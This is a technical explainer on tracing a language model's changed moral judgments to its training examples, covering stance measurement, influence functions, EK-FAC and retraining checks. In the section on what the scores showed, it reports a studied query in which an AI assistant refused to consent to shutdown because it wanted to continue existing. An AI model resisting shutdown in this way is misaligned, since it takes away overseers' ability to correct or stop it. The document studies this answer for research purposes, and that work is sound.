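# Training-data attribution for changes in a language model's moral stance

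## What does it mean to trace a changed moral judgment to training examples?

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. The behaviour can be a single sentence, a wrong fact, or a tendency that shows only over many answers, such as a moral judgment. Suppose a language model calls an act acceptable, its developers train it further on text that the model wrote itself, and afterwards it calls the same act wrong. An attribution method can rank the texts by their estimated contribution to the change. This ranking may not show why the judgment changed. The arguments in the texts may have caused the change, or it may have come from other features of the texts, such as a stern tone, a favourite vocabulary or a statistical pattern that no reader would notice. Distinguishing these causes requires some knowledge of how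 models learn and how researchers measure a model's moral judgments.

### Fine-tuning and checkpoints

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training on a very large body of text does most of the adjusting. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller and more selective set. In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and the training program tries to lower the loss

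$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to the response. The loss is low when the model finds the example responses likely. For each small batch of examples the program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small distance the other way:

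$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta_k).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each training step. Each step changes weights that the model uses for everything it does, and the next step starts from those updated weights, so no example leaves a separate record of itself. Attribution therefore has to estimate each example's effect.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that developers save during training. Anyone with two checkpoints can ask the same questions of the model from before and after a stretch of training.

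Many developers follow supervised fine-tuning with preference optimisation, in which each training example is a pair of responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from the reference copy. SimPO uses no reference copy and requires only that the chosen response score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

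### How a model comes to train on its own text

Self-generated training data is text that a model wrote, selected or scored and that developers use to train that model or its successor. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human feedback with a written list of principles. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes its two stages. In the first stage, developers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. The model answers, criticises its answer using a principle, and writes a revision. The revisions become examples for supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model picks between them using a randomly drawn principle. The feedback model's probabilities for the two answers become the preference label.

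One of the prompts published with *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asks for a critique consisting of a rationale and a short list of required changes. The next asks for a revised answer that uses only that critique and does not refer to the earlier draft. The researchers then fine-tuned a Mistral model on the original prompts and the revised answers. The critique, where any moral argument would be most explicit, was not in the training set. An attribution method that scores training examples can therefore score the revised answer, but not the critique that helped shape it.

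In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the principles that shaped the training text did not have to appear in it either. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b answered questions with a constitution in its instructions. The researchers kept the answers and reasoning that were consistent with the constitution, then removed those instructions and trained on the questions and answers.

The same batch of revisions can be used for supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization (DPO). *Reflect* (2026) trained GPT-4.1-Mini both ways, using 1,664 revised responses for supervised fine-tuning and 1,364 pairs of original and revised responses for DPO. Other developers train a model with rewards it assigns to its own moral arguments, as in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026).

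In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 critiques of answers about people who broke promises, and its developers fine-tune it on the critiques themselves, so the training text includes their arguments. The model's average support for the statement "it was wrong to break the promise" rises from 0.40 before this training to 0.62 after it. Something in the critiques presumably caused the increase, but we have to define what the two figures measure before we can ask what it was.

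### Measuring a moral stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, supply one. They built a set of 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 contested topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. A model answers each question five times, with some randomness in the sampling. GPT-4o then reads each answer and gives a probability that it supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. The model's position on a topic $T$ is the average of these probabilities over questions and answers:

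$$v_\theta(T)_s = \frac{1}{50 \times 5} \sum_{i=1}^{50} \sum_{j=1}^{5} p_{ij}(s).$$

Here $p_{ij}(s)$ is the probability that GPT-4o gives to stance $s$ (support, neutral or oppose) for the model's $j$-th answer to the $i$-th question on the topic.

Two authors checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them. A second classifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label as GPT-4o for about 93% of 25,000 answers.

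Bhatia and colleagues call this average the model's value on a topic and keep the word "stance" for the position in a single answer. For moral questions the average is the more useful notion of a stance, since one answer may be a fluke of sampling. A moral stance, then, is the position a model tends to take on a moral question, measured over many prompts and samples. A stance shift is the difference between two checkpoints, which Bhatia and colleagues call drift magnitude:

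$$M_s(t, t') = v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s - v_{\theta,t}(T)_s.$$

For the promise example, the change on the support option is $0.62 - 0.40 = 0.22$. A second measure, drift time, is the fraction of a training stage's steps that a stance needs to come within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest value it reaches during that stage. A drift time of 0.09 means that the change was essentially complete after 9% of the steps.

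That figure comes from their experiments on supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two popular datasets: WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. Neither dataset was built to teach a view on immigration. With WildChat, the neutral share of the smaller Llama model's answers on immigration rose by 0.38, and the rise took 9% of the training steps. With Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only 0.01, while support rose by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the data. Of the examples that touched on the 11 topics, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

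When Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples, they found that 62% were refusals and only 38% were balanced discussions. They trace the refusals to GPT-3.5, which had written the answers. The new model's measured stance did become more neutral, but this may be due less to anything about immigration than to a habit of declining to answer that it picked up from GPT-3.5.

Preference optimisation had a much smaller effect on two standard datasets, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely changes the values set earlier. Some of their results fit this conclusion less well. On one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, DPO moved support for climate action by 0.01, but PPO moved it by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, which is more than the Alpaca effect on immigration. Their explanation for the generally small effects is convincing: the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets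 differ mostly in length, tone and writing style, and seldom in stance.

In this test, another model wrote a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. DPO on these pairs raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the supporting answers were labelled as preferred, and raised its opposition by 0.46 when the labels were reversed. On abortion, the shifts were 0.84 and 0.90. PPO still hardly moved the model on either topic. Preference optimisation can therefore change a stance a great deal if the paired answers differ in stance and the method does not keep the model too close to its starting point.

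Some evidence points to a similar pattern outside the study of values. In the post *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind compared Gemini models that had received only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning with the production versions. The two scored similarly on a range of safety evaluations. The team warns against extending the result to other model families, and refusing harmful requests is different from judging a moral dilemma.

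*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer check. The researchers took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Their agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, among those that match either group. Supervised fine-tuning produced 11 versions of a Llama model with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, with a training mixture somewhere between 40% and 60%, could bring every version to 0.5. DPO on a balanced mixture, however, left the models close to their starting scores, and an extreme preference shifted only when a clear majority of the training answers opposed it.

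This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning has a strong effect and that the starting point influences the outcome of DPO. It also shows that a later round of the same kind of training can overwrite a stance formed early in fine-tuning, which their result could be misread as ruling out. The promise example involves such a later round, so a shift of 0.22 from 1,000 critiques is not an odd assumption.

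### How much of the shift is measurement error?

The same model can also give different verdicts with no training in between. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had a model rewrite each one in several ways meant to leave the conflict intact, then asked four other models who was at fault. The table gives the share of verdicts that flipped, averaged over the four models.

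| What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| The point of view of the narration | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions or answer categories at all | 55.0% |

Small edits to the wording changed the models' verdicts no more than chance would. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang, changed them considerably more. Some of those changes may be legitimate because, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede, such a rewrite can alter how deliberate an act seems or how close the people in it are, which can matter morally. Verdict changes caused by format are harder to justify, because the story stays the same word for word. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones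 may be steadier. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason at length before answering, and these still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed.

Flips in opposite directions cancel in an average, so a flip rate of 24% does not mean that a stance score is off by 0.24. But flips that mostly go one way do shift the score. With fixed answer categories, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When they received only the story and answered freely, the figure fell to 9.2%. This drop of 29 percentage points occurred with no change to the weights and is larger than the entire shift in the promise example.

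Using identical prompts at both checkpoints removes much of this bias, since any bias that is the same before and after training cancels out in the comparison. It does not cancel out if training changed how the model responds to the format. In an extreme case reported by Liu and colleagues, the models picked the first option listed for at least 94.9% of the questions before any fine-tuning, whatever the options said. Liu and colleagues rightly declined to treat those answers as preferences. Doing so would have shown an enormous apparent shift after fine-tuning, most of it due to the models learning to answer multiple-choice questions.

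Suppose instead that the earlier checkpoint's answers about the promises divide into 0.40 support, 0.40 neutral and 0.20 oppose, and the later one's into 0.62, 0.07 and 0.31. Support has risen by 0.22, as before, but the model still supports the statement twice as often as it opposes it. The change is that it gives far fewer neutral answers, perhaps because every critique it trained on gave a firm verdict. The support figure alone would not show this, which is a good reason to report all three.

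*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a single-author preprint that tests two small models, describes some safeguards for comparing checkpoints. One is a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same checkpoint as if they came from different ones, to see how large a difference appears by chance. Another is to ask each question in several paraphrases and compare the two checkpoints question by question. Paraphrases of one question are not independent evidence, so the statistics must treat the whole question as the unit. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the models' own variability rather than from the AI judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

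For the promises, adding questions makes the estimate of the average change in support more precise. Suppose the change varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 50 questions, the standard error of the average change is $0.4/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.057$, and the 95% interval around 0.22 runs from about 0.11 to 0.33. With ten questions, the interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.47, so there might be no change to explain.

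Kaplan also found that reasoning can hide a shift. He fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave answers that shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning weakened the preferences their models had learned but didn't remove them. A model's moral stance always depends on the setting in which it is measured, so the two checkpoints have to be compared under the same setting.

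### The shift as the thing to trace

An attribution method traces the causes of a query, which is either an output or a number computed from outputs. A single answer from the later checkpoint, such as a paragraph that condemns a broken promise, is the wrong query for a changed judgment, because the earlier checkpoint already supported the statement 40% of the time and might well have written a similar paragraph. Tracing the paragraph would also mix the causes of its verdict with the causes of its grammar, length and choice of examples.

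A better query starts from a fixed set of questions. Let $f(\theta)$ be the average support on them for a model with weights $\theta$. The quantity to explain is

$$\Delta = f(\theta_{\text{after}}) - f(\theta_{\text{before}}).$$

Measuring the change between two checkpoints limits the candidates to the 1,000 critiques used between them, since the pre-training text and all earlier fine-tuning affected both. If $w_i$ is the weight that critique $i$ receives in training, then changing $w_i$ cannot affect the earlier checkpoint, so $\partial \Delta / \partial w_i = \partial f(\theta_{\text{after}}) / \partial w_i$. We can therefore apply an influence function to the later checkpoint. This is a formula that estimates, without retraining, how a model's output would change if one example counted slightly more or less. However, $f$ depends on sampled text and on how a classifier labels it, and has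 no simple gradient. Researchers usually have to substitute something smoother, such as the log-probability of a fixed verdict, and then check that the substitute rises and falls with the stance.

We should not expect the critiques' separate effects to add up to 0.22. If two of them make the same point, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both changes a good deal. Some critiques may also have lowered support. Liu and colleagues found that, on questions the training data covered, their models ended up more one-sided than the data. A modest majority of one group's answers produced a larger majority in the model, so the effect of an example depended on the other examples in the data.

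An attribution also depends on the model's history. Liu and colleagues compared models that had no clear preference for either party after two-stage training. Some had also been neutral after the first stage, while others had a strong preference that the second stage cancelled. An instruction to disregard earlier instructions and give the other side's answer flipped 58% of the relevant answers in the always-neutral models, but only 7% in those that had once leaned Republican and 5% in those that had once leaned Democratic. An attribution for the promise shift is therefore a claim about what the critiques did to one starting checkpoint. The same critiques might have a smaller or larger effect on another model that also scores 0.40.

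### Which examples, which features, and were they good reasons?

Even if the shift is real and the query is well defined, people who ask why the model changed its judgment may mean any of three things.

They may want to know which examples caused the shift. Attribution methods estimate this, and counterfactual retraining can check the estimate by training the model again from the same checkpoint with some examples removed, reweighted or rewritten, and measuring whether support still reaches 0.62. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 critiques clearly account for most of the rise. All 300 argue from reliance, on the grounds that the friend had turned down other plans because she trusted the promise, so breaking it left her worse off than if nobody had promised her anything.

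Removing the 300 critiques cannot show whether the argument from reliance raised the model's support, because it also removes everything else they have in common. They may, for example, be longer than the rest, begin with the verdict, and use "must" where the others use "might". A critique's argumentative content is the premises, inferences and considerations that bear on whether its moral conclusion is right. Its register is its recurring manner, including modal verbs, hedges, sentence structure and layout. If the firm "must" raised the model's support, it was a spurious correlate, a feature that accompanies the argument and changes the judgment without bearing on whether the conclusion is right. The WildChat refusals show that this is a real possibility.

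Asking a model to explain itself is a poor way to find out why its moral judgment changed. Kaplan points out that a model's description of itself comes from the same weights whose change we are trying to explain. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the explanations given by the models they tested varied in confidence and moral vocabulary with how the question was posed, and they regard such explanations as rationalisations of a verdict already reached.

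Even proof that the argument from reliance caused the change would not show whether it was a good reason for the new judgment. Reliance matters a lot when the friend gave up other plans, but little if she had already released the promiser, and it may be outweighed if keeping the promise would have meant leaving an injured stranger by the road. If a model's support for the judgment rose equally in all of these cases, the argument would have affected the model, but the model would have failed to account for these differences. Identifying that failure requires someone to judge how much reliance matters in each case, which is an ethical question that calculations on the model's weights cannot settle.

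## How do influence functions estimate what one example did?

Developers could measure how one critique changed a model's support for a moral judgment by training the model again without that critique and comparing the results. Doing this for each of 1,000 critiques would take 1,000 training runs. An influence function estimates all 1,000 effects from the finished model.

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s for small datasets, some with only a few dozen examples. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique into machine learning, and most later work starts from that version.

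### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples,

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta).$$

Now give one example $z$ a small amount of extra weight, $\epsilon$. The best weights move to

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)\big].$$

Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ amounts to adding a second copy of the example, and setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes the example by cancelling its term in the average. We want to know how fast $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ changes as $\epsilon$ moves away from zero.

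At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new weights satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, the new weights are close to the old ones. Write $\delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ for the difference, and approximate each gradient by its value at the old weights plus its rate of change times $\delta$:

$$\big[\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\big] + \big[H + \epsilon\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta \approx 0.$$

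Here $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around the minimum. Two terms now drop out. $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because the old weights were a minimum, and $\epsilon\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\,\delta$ is the product of two small quantities. What remains is $H\delta \approx -\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, and therefore

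$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This gives the movement of the weights, but we care about the query $f$, such as the log-probability of the verdict that breaking the promise was wrong. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on $f$ is

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

and removing the example should change $f$ by about $-I_f(z)/n$.

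The rightmost term, the example's gradient, combines with the minus sign to give the direction in which the example pushes the weights to lower its own loss. An example that the model already predicts well has a small gradient, so it pushes the weights very little. The inverse Hessian converts the push into a movement of the weights. Where the loss curves sharply, moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, so they move little. Where the loss is nearly flat, the weights can move a long way. The gradient of $f$ then measures how much this movement changes the query.

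The Hessian matters in practice. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and looked for the training images that had affected its answer on one particular 7. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help, but including it showed that many were harmful because the model represented them very differently from that 7.

The sign of an influence score means different things in different papers. If $f$ is the log-probability of a verdict, a positive score means that extra weight on the example makes the verdict more likely. Koh and Liang take $f$ to be the loss on a test example, so helpful examples have negative scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign again, so removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

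The same derivation lets us estimate the effect of replacing $z$ with a rewritten version $z'$. We subtract the score of $z$ from the score of $z'$ and divide by $n$. Koh and Liang used a version of this formula to trace an error to a feature. They trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after leaving out most of the children so that three of the four who remained had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many other children. For one of these errors, the four children in the training set had scores 30 to 40 times larger than those of any other patient. Koh and Liang used the edit formula to find that the variable marking a patient as a child contributed much of these scores. Each patient's record was a list of 127 named features, but a text such as a critique of a broken promise has no separate entry for its tone.

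### A case to check by hand

For example, a model might have a single parameter $\theta$, fitted to the targets 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. The loss on each target $t$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(\theta - t)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 0.55. The query is $f(\theta) = \theta$, so $\nabla f = 1$.

For the last target, the gradient is $\theta - t = 0.55 - 1.0 = -0.45$. The second derivative of every term is 1, so $H = 1$. The influence is $-1 \times (-0.45) = 0.45$, and the predicted effect of removing the target is $-0.45/4 = -0.1125$. Actually removing it moves the fit by $-0.15$, to 0.4, the mean of the other three targets.

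| Target removed | Influence | Predicted change in fit | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.35 | +0.0875 | +0.1167 |
| 0.4 | −0.15 | +0.0375 | +0.0500 |
| 0.6 | +0.05 | −0.0125 | −0.0167 |
| 1.0 | +0.45 | −0.1125 | −0.1500 |

Every prediction has the right sign and rank, but its magnitude is a quarter too small because the derivation dropped the term $\epsilon\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\,\delta$. Each target adds to the curvature of the loss, which limits how far the fit moves. Removing one of the four lowers the curvature from 1 to $1 - \tfrac14 = 0.75$, so the true change is $-0.1125/0.75 = -0.15$. The influence function uses the old curvature because it extrapolates linearly from the slope at $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = -\tfrac14$.

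With 1,000 examples instead of four, the same error for removing one example would be about 0.1%. The error grows when we remove a group. If we remove both 0.6 and 1.0, the two predictions add up to $-0.125$, but the fit actually moves from 0.55 to 0.3, a change of $-0.25$. Removing 300 of 1,000 targets from a model like this would have about 1.4 times the predicted effect.

More parameters can make the problem worse, even when only one example is removed. In a model with as many parameters as examples, a single example may supply most of the curvature in some direction, so removing it lets the weights move far in that direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that influence functions tend to underestimate the effects of removal in this setting, even for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Their correction rescales the scores and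 adds little computation.

### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has only one minimum. Neither assumption holds for a language model. Developers stop training long before the loss stops falling, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ isn't zero. Many different settings of a large network's weights also fit the data about equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and may curve downwards in others. A flat direction has zero curvature, so $H$ can't be inverted.

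The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so $H^{-1}$ becomes $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$. In the one-parameter case, a damping of 0.1 would reduce the last target's influence from 0.45 to $0.45/1.1 \approx 0.41$. Damping keeps the estimate finite but biases it towards zero, most strongly in the directions where the data constrain the model least.

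Koh and Liang thought the estimates could be accurate despite these problems. They trained a small image network of 2,616 parameters, stopped before it converged, and then retrained it without each of the 100 most influential images in turn. The damped estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured effects. However, each retraining run started from the already trained weights, so the network stayed close to them, where the formula applies. Later researchers who retrained from scratch often found that the estimates agreed poorly with the results.

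### What the formula approximates instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain the disagreement by splitting it into five parts:

- The *warm-start gap* is the difference between retraining from the original starting point and retraining from the finished weights.
- The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which holds the new weights near the old ones.
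- The *non-convergence gap* arises because retraining an unfinished model also trains it for longer, which changes it whether or not an example is missing.
- *Linearisation error* comes from the straight-line extension, as in the one-parameter case.
- *Solver error* comes from computing the inverse Hessian only approximately.

The three gaps accounted for most of the disagreement in every neural network they tested, including a small language model. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question. They call the quantity that the formula does approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). In the notation used above, with $\theta^s$ for the finished weights and $h(\theta, x_i)$ for the network's output on example $i$, it is

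$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises any change in the model's predictions on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures the distance between two outputs by subtracting from the loss its straight-line approximation at the old output. For the loss used in language models, this term has the same effect as training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the true answers. The second term raises or lowers the weight of the example being studied, and the third is the damping. At $\epsilon = 0$ the model's final weights already minimise this objective, so training need not have converged.

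The corresponding formula replaces $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights and has no negative curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that this substitution gives the exact influence for the PBRF, although it looks like another approximation to the original formula.

Bae and colleagues removed random images from the training data of five networks and compared the influence estimates with three versions of the true effect. The table gives the correlations for the change in test loss.

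| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They removed only 20 images per network, so the individual figures for retraining are unreliable and the negative ones probably mean little. But the contrast with the last column is too large to attribute to the small sample.

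The score therefore estimates how the finished model would change if we made it fit a critique slightly less well while preserving its other predictions as far as possible. We wanted to know what the model would have become if it had never seen the critique. Bae and colleagues argue that the score's estimate is enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. They regard the effect of longer training as a nuisance that influence functions should leave out.

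For a changed moral judgment, however, the training history matters more. In the promise example, a run without one critique would start from the earlier checkpoint, where support was 0.40, and train on the other 999. The PBRF starts from the later checkpoint, where support is already 0.62. Suppose a few early critiques led the model to treat promises as a matter of reliance, and hundreds of later ones reinforced the habit. The early critiques might have been decisive, but their scores could be close to zero because slightly reducing their weight at the end would barely weaken a habit that the others now sustain.

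### Scaling up to 52 billion parameters

For several years, influence functions required too much computation to use on large language models. The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has more than $10^{21}$ entries, which no computer can store, let alone invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) nevertheless computed scores for four models of up to that size at the AI company Anthropic. The largest models previously studied with influence functions had 300 million parameters.

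They used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the layers of the network as independent, so that each has its own block of curvature. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs there are a million weights, and the block still has $10^{12}$ entries. But the gradient for such a layer is built from two much shorter lists of numbers, the inputs $a$ and the gradients $s$ at the outputs. If the two are statistically independent, the block factors into

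$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[ss^\top].$$

$\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other matrix. $A$ and $S$ have only a million entries each, and inverting them separately is enough to invert their Kronecker product.

Inputs and gradients are not independent, so this factored matrix gets the curvature wrong in many directions. EK-FAC keeps the directions that the factors define and measures the curvature along each one from the gradients of individual examples. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes applying the inverse by rotating a gradient into these directions, dividing each component by its damped curvature, and rotating the result back. Grosse and colleagues do this once for each query. After that, scoring a training example takes only its gradient and a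 dot product.

They checked the scores against the PBRF because retraining such models was not feasible. On small datasets and on a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older iterative method and far faster. A plain dot product between gradients, which ignores curvature, was less accurate. They acknowledge that these checks don't test how well the PBRF matches the effect of training on an example.

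The gradients of the candidate examples were still a problem, because computing them for the whole pre-training corpus would take as much compute as pre-training. One solution was to score only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This biases the search against passages that make the same point in other words. The other solution was to compress the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then compute each training gradient once and use it for every query. At least 10 million unfiltered passages were scanned this way. Developers who want to explain a change from 1,000 critiques can score every critique without a filter. This helps because a filter based on shared vocabulary would favour one of the correlates they are trying to rule out.

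#### Influence of individual tokens

A passage's gradient is the sum of the gradients of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so its influence score can also be split by token. Grosse and colleagues used these token scores to colour the passages and show which sentences mattered.

The colours are easy to misread because the highlighted token is the one before the word the model was learning to predict. Each token's gradient also depends on the rest of the passage, because the network combines information from earlier words and receives corrections from later ones. A bright spot on "must" in a critique may therefore reflect the argument that came before it. Grosse and colleagues say they learned little from whether individual tokens' influence was positive or negative. They also tried deleting tokens mathematically, either by ignoring the token's contribution to the loss or by setting its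 input to zero, which comes closer to estimating what the word itself contributed.

#### What the scores showed

Larger models seemed to generalise from more abstract similarities. One query was an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying it wanted to continue existing and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the passages ranked most influential shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were about unrelated subjects, such as Israeli coalition politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked passages included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew, and a story about a man near death in the desert.

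This offers some hope that a model responds to the content of moral arguments and not only to their wording. But a theme such as the wish to survive is not an argument, and the researchers judged how similar the passages were by reading them. No one altered the passages to test which features mattered.

Influence was also spread across many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Apart from famous quotations, Grosse and colleagues found no answers that the models had copied directly from the training data. A change in moral stance probably has many small causes too.

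The scores were surprisingly sensitive to word order. For a query stating that the first president of the fictional Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, training sentences scored highly if they mentioned the office before the name, even when reworded. When the name came first, the score fell sharply, and deleting the office made almost no further difference. Similarly, a passage of English sentences followed by their Chinese translations scored 0.116 for an English-to-Chinese query, but only 0.030 when each translation came first.

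Grosse and colleagues warn that this finding is about influence functions, and that full training might overcome the effect. Still, order could matter in the promise example. If a critique begins with its verdict, the model learns to predict that verdict from the description of the case alone, because the reasons come afterward. Any effect of the reasons on later verdicts would then have to be less direct.

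#### Since 2023

The models in these experiments are now old, and all four had only been pre-trained. The shutdown answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, so the scores show what made such an answer possible for the underlying model, but not why the assistant gave it. Grosse and colleagues expected fine-tuning to be harder to analyse because many settings of the weights fit a small fine-tuning set equally well, and which one the model reaches depends on the training procedure and on what it learned in pre-training. This difficulty applies to a stance that shifted after fine-tuning on 1,000 critiques.

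Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the layers that process each token separately. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends it to attention heads, which move information between tokens, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose training examples to rewrite. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) drops the assumption that the model has reached a minimum of the training loss. It follows an example's effect through the training steps, so it can account for when the model saw the example.

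*Under the Influence* (2026) tests several influence methods on small GPT-2 models, using behaviours chosen because they plausibly depend on particular examples. Even for these behaviours, interactions between examples mattered considerably, and a formula that scores each example separately cannot represent such interactions.

### Checking the scores against retraining

*Leave-one-out retraining* is the most literal check. It trains one model on the full set $S$ and another on everything except $z_i$, and compares the query in the two models:

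$$f(\theta(S \setminus z_i)) - f(\theta(S)).$$

We obtained the last column of the table for the one-parameter model this way. For a language model, the effect of one example is usually too small to detect. If the 1,000 critiques had contributed equally to the rise of 0.22, each would account for 0.00022, while the standard error of the measured change with 50 questions was 0.057. Removing an example also changes the rest of a training run in ways that have little to do with its content. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore compares the distribution of results across many random seeds with and without the data, instead of comparing a single pair of runs.

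*Subset retraining* removes many examples at once, so the effects are larger. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and compare the results with what the scores predict. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this into a standard measure, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). If $\tau_i$ is the attribution score of example $i$, the prediction for a subset $S_j$ is the sum of the scores of its members, $g(S_j) = \sum_{i \in S_j}\tau_i$. With $m$ subsets of equal size, the LDS is

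$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(\theta(S_j))\}_{j=1}^m,\ \{g(S_j)\}_{j=1}^m\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation. It equals 1 if the scores put the retrained models in exactly the right order and is around 0 if they are useless. Park and colleagues suggest 100 to 500 retrained models for a stable estimate. On their image and text classifiers, influence functions scored well below TRAK, the method they were proposing.

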